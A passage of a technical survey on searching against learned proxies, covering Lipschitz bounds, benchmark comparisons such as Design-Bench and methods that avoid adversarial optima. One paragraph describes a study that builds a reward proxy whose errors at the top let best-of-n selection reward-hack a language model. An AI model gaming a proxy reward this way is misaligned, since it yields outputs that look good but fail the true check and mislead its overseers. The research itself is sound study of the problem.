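Bounding L in these ways does not bound β, which the ascent lemma needs, but with a smooth activation a bound on β is possible. For example, suppose a network has one hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU whose second derivative is at most 1/4. If unit j has input weights w_j and output weight a_j, then

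β ≤ (1/4) Σⱼ |a_j| ‖w_j‖².

With 100 units, output weights of size 0.1 and input weights of norm 1, β is at most 2.5, so any step size up to 0.4 raises the proxy's score.

A Lipschitz bound computed by multiplying the layers' spectral norms can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 1/3, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave vectors unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 9. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about 3.5 billion. An engineer who relied on that bound would conclude that only tiny steps were safe.

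Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* notes, so it is generally out of reach for large networks. Methods between the product and the exact constant use more information about the network. LipSDP, described in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), uses the known range of an activation function's slope. It turns the search for the best bound into a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. The result is often much tighter than the product, but the problem grows with the network's depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP, which is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region but takes considerably more computation.

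A local bound may be enough for a search that stays near its starting point. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates the Lipschitz constant within a given input region, which can give a tighter value than a bound for the whole space. An engineer could use this value to calculate the number of safe steps within that region, although it would still be a constant of the proxy, not the verifier.

Tight Lipschitz bounds can also make a network fit its data less well. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One earlier network with 236 million parameters classified 73.3% of the images correctly, whereas good unconstrained networks exceed 95%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a network of the same design classified 47.8% correctly. These networks were trained to resist attacks as well as to classify, so the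 bound is not the only reason for the lower accuracy.

The earlier lower bound means that a proxy for the verifier needs L of at least 0.71 to match opposite verdicts on two programs that differ in one token. With L = 0.35, it must be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constraint to keep a learned model's scores for advertising bids from changing sharply away from the data, but also notes that too small a constant would prevent the model from fitting the data at all.

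In their models of walking robots, Moore and colleagues gave each layer an adjustable constant and penalised the product of the constants when it exceeded a chosen limit. In an earlier version of this method, by other researchers, the penalty could shrink the constants unevenly. When Moore and colleagues tried that version on small test problems, the first layer's constant fell below 0.03 and training stalled. They prevented this by changing the parameterisation so that the penalty acted equally on every layer. In the robot experiments, moderate limits gave the best control. Very tight limits slowed learning. With loose limits or none, the models predicted well, but their slopes changed so abruptly that planning with them was worse.

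## Experiments in which the true function is known

Experiments can show how often a search that follows a proxy's gradient goes wrong in practice, which worst-case bounds do not. The experimenter must be able to compute the true value of every point the search reaches, so the true function is usually one that is quick to evaluate, such as a formula, a small network or a short program. The experimenter can then change one part of the procedure, run it again and see how the true value changes.

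### Gradient search and random search at the same score

In one informal experiment, two researchers at a workshop tested whether gradient search does more harm than picking high-scoring points at random. Their true function was a network with three hidden layers of ten tanh units, which took ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returned another. Freshly initialised networks were so smooth that a proxy learned them easily, so the researchers first trained the network on 1,023 random data points to make it more irregular. They then trained a proxy with the same architecture on the true function's values at 50 random points. Placing a label within 0.25 of every point in each coordinate would have taken 1,024 labels, so the 50 labels left large gaps between them.

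Next, they drew a million random points and moved a copy of each by 50 gradient steps of size 0.1 on the proxy. They sorted both groups into narrow bins by proxy score and compared the average true values within each bin. Over ten repeats with new networks, the optimised points fairly consistently had lower average true values than random points with the same score.

Optimised points score higher than random ones, so comparing the groups without matching their scores would have mixed the effect of gradient search with the optimizer's curse, which inflates high scores however a search finds them. Suppose someone draws 100 random points and keeps the one with the highest score, 0.8. Only the score influenced the choice, so the chosen point has the same expected true value as any random point that scores 0.8. The researchers tested this kind of selection as a check and found no difference, as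 expected. Gradient search moves the points, so those it brings up to 0.8 can differ from random points with that score.

In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, about one random input in 4,300 from the data's distribution scores 3.5 or more. Such an input has a large u and small values elsewhere, so V accepts it. Gradient ascent from the origin also reaches a score of 3.5, but at u = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1.58, where V rejects the input.

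The researchers then trained a proxy to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. This reversed the result, and the optimised points had higher true values than random points with the same score.

A simple model suggests why the sign can go either way. Suppose that the true function F and the error e are independent over random points, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random point that scores 4 then has an average true value of 2, because half of its score is error. Now suppose a search starts at a point that scores 0 and climbs to 4. If the slopes of F and e are unrelated, the real share of the gain is about

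‖∇F‖² / (‖∇F‖² + ‖∇e‖²).

If the error's slopes are twice as steep as those of F, this share is one-fifth and the search ends at a true value of about 0.8, which is worse than the random point's 2. If they are half as steep, the share is four-fifths and the search ends at about 3.2. So for errors of a given size, gradient search does worse than random sampling when the error's slopes are steeper than F's. Training on gradients directly penalises steep errors, which is consistent with the reversal.

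However, the second proxy learned from 500 numbers and the first from only 50, because a gradient in ten dimensions consists of ten numbers. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. The experiment also covered only one kind of network, and a similar test with random polynomials was inconclusive.

Selection without gradients can also fail badly if the proxy's errors are concentrated at the top of its range. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs such a proxy. It equals the true reward for most responses, but among the highest-scoring ones it falls as the true reward rises. If this affects the top 1% of responses and they still outrank the rest, the best of 10 samples comes from that group about 10% of the time and the best of 100 about 63% of the time. The experiment shows how selecting from more samples exposes this kind of error, but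 not how often trained proxies have it, because the researchers built in the error.

### Matching gradients when the labels are verdicts

The gradient-trained proxy in the tanh experiment needed the true function's gradients, but the gradient of a discrete verifier V is zero almost everywhere. A proxy that matched it perfectly would be flat, so the search would not move.

One could instead train the approximation to match differences in V's output between neighbouring programs, by changing one token at a time and rerunning the tests. A four-token program has 20 such neighbours. If V accepts only the hidden target, the verdict changes only between the target and its neighbours, so only 21 of the 1,296 four-token programs have any non-zero difference. For twelve-token programs, only 61 of 2.2 billion do. The fraction of tests passed would probably give more non-zero differences, but collecting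 them requires new runs of the test suite, which offline optimisation does not allow.

The gradient-matching loss of Hoang and colleagues, described earlier, avoids new oracle calls by comparing the proxy's slopes with differences between existing labels. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of labels, they use only some of the pairs. They sort the training inputs into bins by label, draw one input from each bin and join these inputs into a path along which the label never falls.

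If a path joins labelled programs and never goes from an accepted program to a rejected one, its accept-or-reject label rises at most once, on the segment from a rejected program to an accepted one. A proxy that fits the labels has an average slope of zero on every other segment. On the segment where the label rises, the labels do not show where the verdict changes, so the proxy can place the rise anywhere along it.

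Hoang and colleagues tested whether gradient matching improves a proxy's gradients on the Shekel function, a standard test function with several peaks, in four dimensions. They trained one proxy by gradient matching and another by ordinary regression, using the same inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. They measured the gap between each proxy's gradient and the true gradient at 1,000 test inputs from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance α, for α = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The two methods did equally well at α = 1, and gradient matching had clearly smaller errors as α decreased.

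Reducing α moves the test inputs towards the centre, where the training inputs are most densely packed. At α = 0.1, a test input is about 0.6 from the centre on average, compared with 1.9 for a training input. The paper describes a smaller α as a larger departure from the training data. The distribution does change, but a search that leaves the data would normally move away from the centre, which an α above 1 would have tested.

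The experiment is therefore evidence that gradient matching can improve slopes in the middle of the data. The tie at α = 1, where most test inputs are further out, gives some reason to doubt that gradient matching also helps outside the data.

Small data sets make the problem harder, because the labels of a few widely spaced inputs do little to determine the slope at any one point. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) proposes also learning from a population of synthetic functions. If the oracle resembles those functions, the proxy's gradients are likely to align better with the oracle's. For a test suite, this would require synthetic verifiers with similar criteria for accepting programs.

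### Proxies that propose points and proxies that replace gradients

A search that can call the oracle can also use the proxy to generate candidate points and keep only those that turn out to be better. Bian and Xie compared this with using the proxy's gradient in place of the solver's own gradient. They tested thirteen smooth functions in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions with three starting points each, giving 117 problem instances. The aim was to minimise each function from its values alone, with at most 100(d + 1) evaluations in d dimensions. They kept the network design, the training procedure and the base solver the same in the main comparison.

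The base solver estimates the gradient by changing each of the d coordinates slightly and measuring the effect, which takes d + 1 evaluations. It then steps downhill and accepts the new point if the true value has fallen enough.

In the proposing version, the solver also trains a small network on recent values and gradient estimates after each accepted step. It takes a gradient step on this network, evaluates the true function once at the new point, and keeps the point only if the true value falls by at least a set amount. It continues until a point is rejected, then returns to the base method. A rejected proposal uses one evaluation, but an accepted one can save the d + 1 evaluations needed for another gradient estimate.

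In the replacing version, the solver uses the network's gradient instead of its own estimate once it has enough data. It still tests each step on the true function, and goes back to estimating the gradient after repeated failures.

The table shows how many of the 117 instances each method solved. A method solves an instance if it achieves a given share of the largest improvement that any compared method found. The trust-region solver and Py-BOBYQA, a released software package, both fit quadratic models to the function's values.

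| Method | 99.9% of the largest improvement | 99.999% of the largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Base solver | 93 | 67 |
| Base solver, proxy proposes points | 100 | 84 |
| Same, but proxy trained on values only | 94 | 66 |
| Base solver, proxy's gradient replaces the estimate | 100 | 65 |
| Trust-region solver | 102 | 88 |
| Trust-region solver, proxy proposes points | 103 | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA | 116 | 103 |

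At the stricter target, proposing points raised the number of instances solved from 67 to 84 out of 117, while replacing the gradient lowered it to 65. That loss is only two instances, and the 117 instances come from only thirteen functions. At the looser target, replacing the gradient solved seven more instances than the base solver.

The record of individual steps is stronger evidence against replacement. No step along the replacing proxy's gradient passed the test on the true function, and the solver returned to its own gradient estimate about 700 times. All of its progress therefore came from estimated gradients, which leaves its gain at the looser target unexplained.

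By contrast, the solver accepted 70% of the points in the proposing version, which used the same kind of network. One likely reason is that the proposing version obtains a new gradient estimate before each round of proposals and trains its network on it. The replacing version skips this step, so its network may have no recent gradient near the current point. Bian and Xie acknowledge that the two versions also differ in how much evaluation they require, how many proposals they make and what data they train on, and call the comparison "not a causal isolation of the role variable".

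Both versions check every step against the true function, so neither reproduces an offline search, which has no such check to reject bad steps. Bian and Xie report one result for replacement without the check. On a function with slight noise, it ended at a median value of 5.4, compared with 0.066 for the base solver.

### What gradient training added

Bian and Xie also removed the gradient term from the proxy's training loss and left the rest of the proposing version unchanged. The solver then accepted 496 of 3,354 proposals (14.8%), down from 7,488 of 10,650 (70.3%). The number of instances solved to the stricter target fell from 84 to 66, one fewer than the base solver solved without a proxy. The version trained with the gradient term reached a lower final value on 77 instances, a higher one on 25 and the same value on 15.

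This is the best evidence here for training on gradients, because the two versions start with the same solver and differ only in the loss. But the gradient estimates contain extra information, since they summarise evaluations not in the list of values. The training set holds at most 10(d + 1) values and ten gradients of d numbers each, so the gradient term roughly doubles the amount of data. As in the tanh experiment, some of the benefit may come from having more data.

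Adding gradients to the training had a smaller effect on the proxy's gradient in Bian and Xie's test on random points in a ball, described earlier. It reduced the largest gradient error by a factor of 1.16 to 1.66, depending on the radius. Neither this nor a second hidden layer removed the error that remained in very small balls. The two results are hard to compare directly because the training data in this test differed from the data that a search collects, but they suggest that a modest improvement in gradients could matter a great deal to a search.

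Bian and Xie found that one of the best predictors of a proposal's failure was the norm of the proxy's gradient divided by the norm of the solver's own gradient estimate. The average acceptance rate was 48% in the quarter of iterations where this ratio was lowest and under 5% in the quarter where it was highest. The angle between the two gradients was a much weaker predictor. Proposals therefore tended to fail where the proxy was much steeper than the true function, as one would expect if much of the proxy's slope came from error.

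An offline search cannot calculate this ratio, because the solver's estimate requires oracle calls. Even with those calls, skipping proposals whenever the ratio exceeded 1 reduced the number of instances solved from 109 to 97 in a separate comparison. Skipping a bad proposal saved only one evaluation, and too many of the skipped proposals would have been good.

### How much room the solver leaves

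The benefit of proposing points depended on the solver. The trust-region solver solved 88 instances at the stricter target without the same kind of proxy and 86 with it. That solver already builds a quadratic model from the values it has collected, which left little for the network to improve. Py-BOBYQA solved 103 instances without any network.

The network did better on one function, extended Wood, whose minimum lies at the end of a narrow curved valley. The base solver with proposals solved seven of the function's nine instances, while Py-BOBYQA solved four. But the network did worse on two other functions with similar valleys, and Bian and Xie found no measure that predicted where it would do better.

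Bian and Xie found no advantage for the neural proxy over Py-BOBYQA in high dimensions, where neural proxies are often expected to do better because quadratic models need many points. In 64 dimensions, the proposing version solved seven of the thirteen problems and their own trust-region solver solved five. They then ran Py-BOBYQA, which solved twelve, showing that the proposing version's lead came from a weakness in their implementation of the trust-region method. In 128 dimensions, Py-BOBYQA solved ten problems, the proposing version eight and their own solver six.

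Another experiment applied the method to a simulated inventory system with random demand, where each oracle call returns a noisy cost. The original base solver usually made no progress, because the noise obscured the differences it was measuring. The most important repair was averaging ten runs per evaluation, and the repaired solver cut the cost by a median of 10.40 units. Adding the proxy to the repaired solver made no measurable difference. With the same start and the same random demand, the median difference in cost between the two versions was 0.00. Across thirty runs of the repaired solver, the proxy made only 31 proposals, because the base solver stopped before collecting much data. A deterministic test suite has no noise, so checking a proposal against it takes only one run.

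Fuzzing is a discrete case that shares some of the same features. A fuzzer runs each generated input on the real program, so a misleading gradient wastes a run but cannot make a useless input look useful. As with the trust-region solver, strong existing methods may have left the proxy little to add, which could help explain the poor results Nicolae and colleagues reported.

### Discrete functions with an exact answer

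Experiments in which the true function is known can show that a change in training or in how the proxy is used causes a change in the true result. They also make it possible to compare methods fairly on the same problems. But most of the controlled evidence comes from smooth functions with at most 16 inputs, and a method that works on these may not work on a discrete verifier, even if every proposal is checked.

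If a search uses the proposing method and keeps a new program only when its verdict improves, it rejects every proposal except the hidden target, because every other program it tries has a verdict of 0. It therefore never gets further than one round of proposals from its starting point. The check still prevents the search from returning a rejected program as a success, but it doesn't show whether a rejected program is closer to the target. If the search compared the fraction of tests passed instead, it could keep some intermediate programs.

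The token programs of M and Karmakar have an exact discrete oracle, but their search used selection rather than gradients. Ehrlich functions, introduced in *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (2024), offer a larger test. They imitate protein sequence design, but a computer can evaluate them exactly and almost instantly. An Ehrlich function first applies a validity rule, which bans certain pairs of adjacent tokens. It then scores a valid sequence by how much of several hidden patterns it contains. Each pattern is a list of tokens with fixed gaps between them.

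The validity rule works like a discrete verifier. Suppose a tenth of the possible next tokens are banned after each token. A random sequence of 32 tokens has 31 adjacent pairs, so the chance that none is banned is 0.9³¹, or about 4%. Changing one token in a valid sequence can create a banned pair and make the whole sequence invalid.

The score for valid sequences rises in steps. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024), which uses Ehrlich functions to evaluate language models as sequence designers, describes a precision setting that determines the number of steps. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses 32 possible tokens, sequences of length 32 and four patterns of four tokens each. Its precision setting is four, so each token placed correctly in a pattern can count towards the score. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible sequences, too many to check one by one, but Ehrlich functions are constructed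 so that a valid sequence containing every pattern always exists.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, an invalid sequence scores minus infinity. An engineer cannot fit a proxy to that score with squared loss, and must either replace it with a low finite number or train a separate model of validity. Either way, the model still has to approximate the verifier by inferring from labels which adjacent pairs are banned.

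The equal-score comparison from the tanh experiment could be run on these functions with little change. An experimenter could train one proxy, run gradient search and random sampling on it, and count how many sequences from each method are invalid at the same proxy score. Such benchmarks are usually used to compare complete optimisation methods, which does not separate the effect of following the gradient from the effects of the starting points, the proxy and the way each method turns its result back into a sequence.

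## Design benchmarks scored by a withheld oracle

Researchers compare most offline design methods on benchmarks built from real or simulated design problems. The organisers take a large set of designs with known scores, hide the best ones and release the rest. A method fits a proxy to the released designs, searches without new labels and returns a batch of candidates. The organisers then score the candidates with an oracle that the method could not call. If the search ended at adversarial optima, these scores will be low, and may be lower than those of the designs the search started from.

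### Exact and learned oracles

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng et al., 2022) is a popular collection of such tasks. Trabucco and colleagues used seven of them to test conservative objective models. The oracle computes or looks up the true score in four of these tasks and is itself a model fitted to data in the other three.

| Task | What the method designs | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60 numbers describing a robot's body | Exact (simulation) |
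| D'Kitty | 56 numbers describing a robot's body | Exact (simulation) |
| Hopper | 5,126 weights of a network that controls a robot | Exact (simulation) |
| TF-Bind-8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters that certain proteins should bind to | Exact (laboratory measurements) |
| Superconductor | 86 numbers describing a material | Learned (random forest) |
| GFP | Sequence of a fluorescent protein | Learned (transformer) |
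| UTR | DNA sequence of 50 letters | Learned (ResNet) |

A learned oracle gives weaker evidence because it can make the same mistakes as the proxy. Its training data normally include the designs released to the method, so both models may overestimate the same unlabelled designs. If they do, the benchmark counts an adversarial optimum as a success. A random forest also cannot reject a design. It predicts by averaging labels from its training data, so even an impossible material gets a temperature within the measured range. On the GFP task, eight of the ten methods that Trabucco and colleagues compared scored either 0.864 or 0.865, so the task is little use for ranking them.

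The scoring rule is lenient too. Each method returns 128 candidates and is usually scored on the best one. If each candidate had an independent 5% chance of being good, at least one would be good 99.9% of the time. A method can therefore score well even if most of its candidates are adversarial optima.

None of the seven oracles gives accept-or-reject verdicts, so these benchmarks are closer to a test suite that reports the fraction of tests passed than to a verifier. If the organisers withheld the best designs from a verifier's data, only rejected inputs would remain and a proxy would have nothing to learn.

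### Where plain gradient ascent fails and where it works

Qian and colleagues compare 25 methods on Ant, D'Kitty, Superconductor, TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10, which is a ten-letter version of the DNA task. They ran five of the methods themselves and took the other results from an earlier paper. In the full data set, including the hidden designs, 0 is the score of the worst design and 1 is the score of the best.

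On both robot tasks, plain gradient ascent did worse than returning the best design in the released data. On Ant, its best design scored 0.273 on average, compared with 0.565 for the best released design. On D'Kitty, it scored 0.853, compared with 0.884.

On the other three tasks, ascent improved on the data considerably. The best score rose from 0.400 to 0.510 on Superconductor, from 0.439 to 0.969 on TF-Bind-8 and from 0.467 to 0.646 on TF-Bind-10. Learned oracles cannot fully explain these successes, because TF-Bind-8 has an exact oracle. Better coverage probably helped on that task, since the released data contain 32,898 designs, about half the number of possible eight-letter DNA sequences (65,536). Any string of the four letters is also a possible DNA sequence, whereas a robot with arbitrary proportions may be unable to walk.

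High dimension alone does not make ascent fail either. Hopper has 5,126 inputs and only 3,200 labelled designs, but in Trabucco and colleagues' table plain ascent averaged 1.035 on it, slightly above the best released design at 1.0. Ascent on the average of several proxies reached 1.586. These results had standard deviations of nearly 0.5 between runs. *Design-Bench* noted the "comparatively high efficacy" of simple baselines, including plain gradient ascent, and concluded that the field needed more careful tuning and standardisation.

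### How far the proxy and the oracle part

Benchmark tables usually list only the oracle's scores, so they don't show how far the proxy's predictions exceeded them. Two engineering papers from 2026 compare the predictions with the scores.

Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure*, placed 15 sensors on the ceiling of an underground car park. Their oracle scored each layout on 180 simulated leaks, by how many leaks the sensors detected, how quickly they detected them and how much of the floor they covered. The proxy was a network trained on 800 scored layouts. In preliminary runs with an unconstrained search, the oracle's score was 0.11 below the proxy's prediction.

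The overestimate was 2.5 times the difference between the score of an ordinary grid of sensors (0.782) and that of the best layout from a genetic algorithm (0.826). Wang and colleagues call the unconstrained layout "effectively useless". The proxy they eventually used explained about 85% of the variation in score among held-out layouts, so a network can do fairly well on an ordinary accuracy test and still need a constraint.

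Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, found a more extreme failure when designing a glider's wing. Their proxy was NeuralFoil, a network trained on results from XFoil, which simulates airflow around a wing section. The search adjusted 18 numbers describing the section so that the glider could land in a short distance. Without a constraint on the proxy's confidence, the predicted cost fell to 160, compared with 192 with the constraint, but the upper surface of the resulting wing crossed the lower one.

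XFoil, the oracle, failed to reach a solution at 92% of the flight conditions near the planned path. At the remaining conditions, the proxy's median error was 13%, which probably understates the problem because it excludes every condition where XFoil failed. This is close to what happens with a discrete verifier, because the proxy gave a good score to a design that the oracle mostly did not score.

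### Lowering the score where ascent ends

Conservative objective models try to stop the optimiser from selecting overestimates. During training, Trabucco and colleagues repeatedly take labelled designs, run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each on the current proxy, and lower the proxy's score at the points where ascent ends. To avoid pulling every score down, they also raise the scores of the labelled designs. The training loss is

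average squared error + α(average f at the end points − average f at the labelled designs).

The end points have no labels, so training pushes down the scores of good designs there as well as bad ones. Overestimates remain if α is too small, and the search cannot leave the data if α is too large. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically during training to keep the difference in brackets below 0.5 for continuous tasks and 2.0 for discrete ones.

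The final search also takes 50 steps. Training has lowered the proxy's scores only around points that ascent reaches in that many steps, so a longer search could go past them to points where training has not lowered the scores.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the proxy's average score at the end points is no higher than their average true score. Individual end points can still be overestimates. The proof assumes that the true function has a Lipschitz constant, but a verifier applied to rounded points has none. The bound also has an extra error term, because the final search starts from the best labelled design and may end some distance from the points used in training. A conservative proxy also need not be useful. The earlier sum of bumps never overestimates a program, but it cannot lead a search to a new accepted one.

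In the original tests, conservative models had an average normalised score of 0.985 over seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain ascent and 0.852 for ascent on the average of several proxies. In Qian and colleagues' table, conservative models raised the score from 0.273 to 0.916 on Ant and from 0.853 to 0.949 on D'Kitty, but did slightly worse than plain ascent on the table's other three tasks. Lowering the scores of unlabelled designs appears to hurt performance when the proxy's gradient was already useful.

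### Choosing among interpolants

Some remedies are meant to make training produce a better interpolant. Yu, Ahn and colleagues introduced one in 2021, called robust model adaptation (RoMA), which favours locally smooth functions. They first train the proxy to be stable under small changes to its input. During the search, they adjust the proxy's weights again to keep it smooth around the current candidates.

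Encouraging smoothness can remove narrow false peaks but not broad ones, which are already smooth. Trabucco and colleagues also warn that it may not work when the true function is not smooth, as with a verifier. In Qian and colleagues' table, RoMA scored 0.430 on Ant, better than plain ascent, but did worse than plain ascent on the other four tasks. It fell short of the best released design on both robot tasks.

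Another family of remedies penalises sensitivity to the proxy's weights. If a tiny change to the weights would greatly change a prediction, the labels probably do not determine that prediction well. The earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant coordinates shows how this could help. If each of the small slopes changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, the score changes by about s‖w‖, which is 0.32s for a typical labelled input but 1.58s at the point where ascent reaches u = 1.

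In this linear proxy, the sensitivity depends on the input but not on the weights, so a penalty during training cannot reduce it. Subtracting the sensitivity from the score during the search would work better, because it would penalise increases in ‖w‖. In a deep network, the sensitivity also depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. But small changes to the weights produce only functions similar to the trained one, and similar functions can all be wrong about the same input.

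Proxies trained from different random weights may learn different functions, so a cautious search can maximise the lowest of their scores. On Ant, this raised the result from 0.293 to 0.479 in Trabucco and colleagues' tests, but only from 0.273 to 0.282 in Qian and colleagues' table. Both improved results are below the score of the best released design, so the separately trained proxies must often have overestimated the same bad robots.

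### Keeping the search near its data

A search can avoid many of the proxy's errors by staying close to labelled designs. Source-critic regularisation measures closeness with a second network, the critic c. Training gives the critic high values on labelled designs and low values on the search's candidates, while keeping its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. For any candidate x,

average c over the data − c(x) ≤ average distance from x to the data.

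If the critic's average score on the data is 5 and its score for a candidate is 2, the candidate must be at least 3 away from the labelled designs on average. The search maximises the proxy's score minus a multiple of this drop in the critic's score. The drop is only a lower bound on the average distance, so a candidate with a small drop can still be far from the data.

GABO combines a source critic with Bayesian optimisation. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, it did worse than plain gradient ascent on all five tasks and scored only 0.038 on Ant. Because Bayesian optimisation chooses new points using a probabilistic model instead of following the proxy's gradient, this result doesn't show whether adding a critic to gradient ascent would help.

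The two engineering papers constrained gradient search more directly. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that grows once the sensors move more than 5 m from a layout the simulator had already scored. Together with some other changes, this trust region made the search far more accurate, reducing the gap from −0.11 to +0.017. The final layout scored 0.8165, slightly below the best design already available, which a genetic algorithm had found and which scored 0.826. The same algorithm had supplied the training layouts and three-quarters of the starting points.

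NeuralFoil provides a confidence score with each prediction. Affinita and colleagues required this score to be at least 0.6 at the flying conditions near the glider's current path, and updated those conditions whenever the wing and its path changed. This is close to requiring accuracy only where the optimiser searches, although a confident prediction can still be wrong. The average confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error fell from 13% to 3.5%.

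The constrained search also produced better wings according to XFoil, with an average landing cost of 184, compared with 230 to 248 for the other methods that found a feasible design from every starting shape. Gradient search can therefore beat gradient-free search on the oracle's measure when the proxy is good and can signal where it is unreliable. XFoil also produced the proxy's training data, so this comparison tests the proxy's error, not how a real glider would fly.

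### Learning better steps

Some methods keep the proxy's gradient but change how the search uses it. PGS, or policy-guided search, learns a policy from sequences of good labelled designs. At each step, the policy adjusts the move given by the proxy's gradient.

In the example with 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, a suitable policy would increase u and leave the others unchanged. But the labelled inputs hardly vary in those coordinates, so they contain little evidence that changing them is harmful. PGS raised the score to 0.715 on Ant and 0.954 on D'Kitty, but did worse than plain ascent on the other three tasks.

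UGTL, Qian and colleagues' trajectory-learning method, builds complete search paths from labelled designs. Each path has 64 designs and starts from one of the lowest-scoring 20%. At each step, the method picks at random from the 20 nearest unused designs whose scores are close to or above the best so far on the path, favouring those that lie in the direction of the proxy's gradient.

That gradient comes from the average of ten networks, and the preference weakens where the networks disagree. Even when they agree perfectly, a design directly along the gradient is at most e² (about seven) times as likely to be chosen as one in the opposite direction. A bad gradient can therefore lead to a poor choice, but only among labelled designs.

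Qian and colleagues keep the half of the paths that improve most and use them to train a diffusion model, which generates new examples by gradually removing noise. They then use the model to extend existing paths towards a target score 1.3 or 1.5 times the best in the data, which again takes the search beyond its labels. To choose the final candidates, they group the 2,048 generated designs with the highest proxy scores into 128 clusters and take the highest-scoring design from each. Selecting by proxy score still favours overestimates, but the clustering prevents all the candidates from sharing the same false peak.

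Three earlier methods gave better results in almost all cases when they used UGTL's path construction instead of their own. This is better evidence for the path construction than UGTL's overall score, which also depends on the diffusion model and the selection of candidates.

### Results across tasks

The table shows selected results from Qian and colleagues. The last column is each method's average rank out of 25, where 1 is best.

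| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best released design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Plain ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Ascent on average of several proxies | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
| Conservative models | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
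| RoMA | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 20.1 |
| GABO | 0.038 | 0.719 | 0.374 | 0.926 | 0.619 | 21.1 |
| PGS | 0.715 | 0.954 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 14.6 |
| Gradient matching | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 8.7 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

No method was best on every task. UGTL had the best average rank, but it came first only on Superconductor and TF-Bind-10. Its lead over plain ascent on those two tasks was less than two standard errors over eight runs, so it could be due to chance. On TF-Bind-8, the best of all 25 methods was gradient ascent on the average of several proxies. A method that trains the proxy to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores had the second-best average rank, 4.8.

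Average rank can also be misleading because it ignores the size of the differences. Plain ascent ranks above PGS, but PGS improved on the best released design in all five tasks, while plain ascent did worse than that design in two. An engineer who can build only one design might well prefer PGS.

Conservative models clearly help on the robot tasks, and plain ascent does slightly better on the others. An engineer working offline cannot run the oracle to find out which kind of task they have, so choosing the right method in advance is difficult. *Design-Bench* lists the offline selection of models and settings as a problem for future work.

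### Gradient ascent on regulatory DNA

Some of the strongest evidence that ascent need not fail comes from Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*. They designed 200-letter enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, using laboratory measurements from three types of human cell. They trained an oracle on all the measurements, and a proxy on about half of them that excluded sequences with activity above a chosen percentile.

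Earlier work had suggested that plain gradient ascent would produce adversarial examples with poor scores. On K562 cells, the oracle's score instead rose substantially at the start of the search, even when the proxy's training data excluded the top 40% of sequences. In some settings, the oracle's score later fell while the proxy's kept rising.

The two models' scores differed widely, partly because the proxy was trained without any highly active sequences and so underestimated how active a sequence could be. Its gradient could still point towards an improvement.

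Yang and colleagues also compared ascent with five other methods after excluding the top 40% of sequences. They averaged the oracle's scores for the best 16 of 256 designs. Ascent came first on HepG2 cells with 0.59. It came fifth on K562 cells, with 0.52 against the best method's 0.66, and last on SK-N-SH cells, with 0.48 against 0.69. But only about a tenth of the measured sequences exceed 0.45, so ascent moved well beyond its training data on all three cell types.

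One likely reason is that enhancer activity depends heavily on short patterns to which proteins bind. A model given only the count of each pattern had a correlation of about 0.65 with measured activity, compared with about 0.84 for a large network given the whole sequence. If each useful pattern adds to the total, as in the additive functions described earlier, a proxy can learn its effect from low-scoring sequences, and the search can then combine many such patterns. Programs are different because two changes may each fail a test alone but pass it together.

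DNA also has no obvious equivalent of an invalid program. Yang and colleagues point out that DNA sequences lack the physical constraints that rule out many molecules and proteins, and that many data sets in this field come from random sequences. A search is therefore less likely to reach a region where every design fails.

The oracle's scores may also be too high. It is a learned model whose training data include all of the proxy's, so some of the apparent improvement could be error the two models share. Yang and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand why ascent performed so well. Measuring the final sequences in living cells would show how much of the improvement is real.

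## Learned verifiers used in practice

Engineers also use learned verifiers to judge what language models write. In mathematics, a program can quickly compare a solution's final answer with the known one, so researchers can measure how often high-scoring solutions are wrong. A search can follow the learned verifier's gradient with respect to the input, pass that gradient to the weights of a generator, or use only the scores to choose among samples. Choosing among samples can also find inputs that score highly but fail the real check. However, it is weaker evidence about gradient-based optimisation because it doesn't use the gradient.

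### Choosing among sampled solutions

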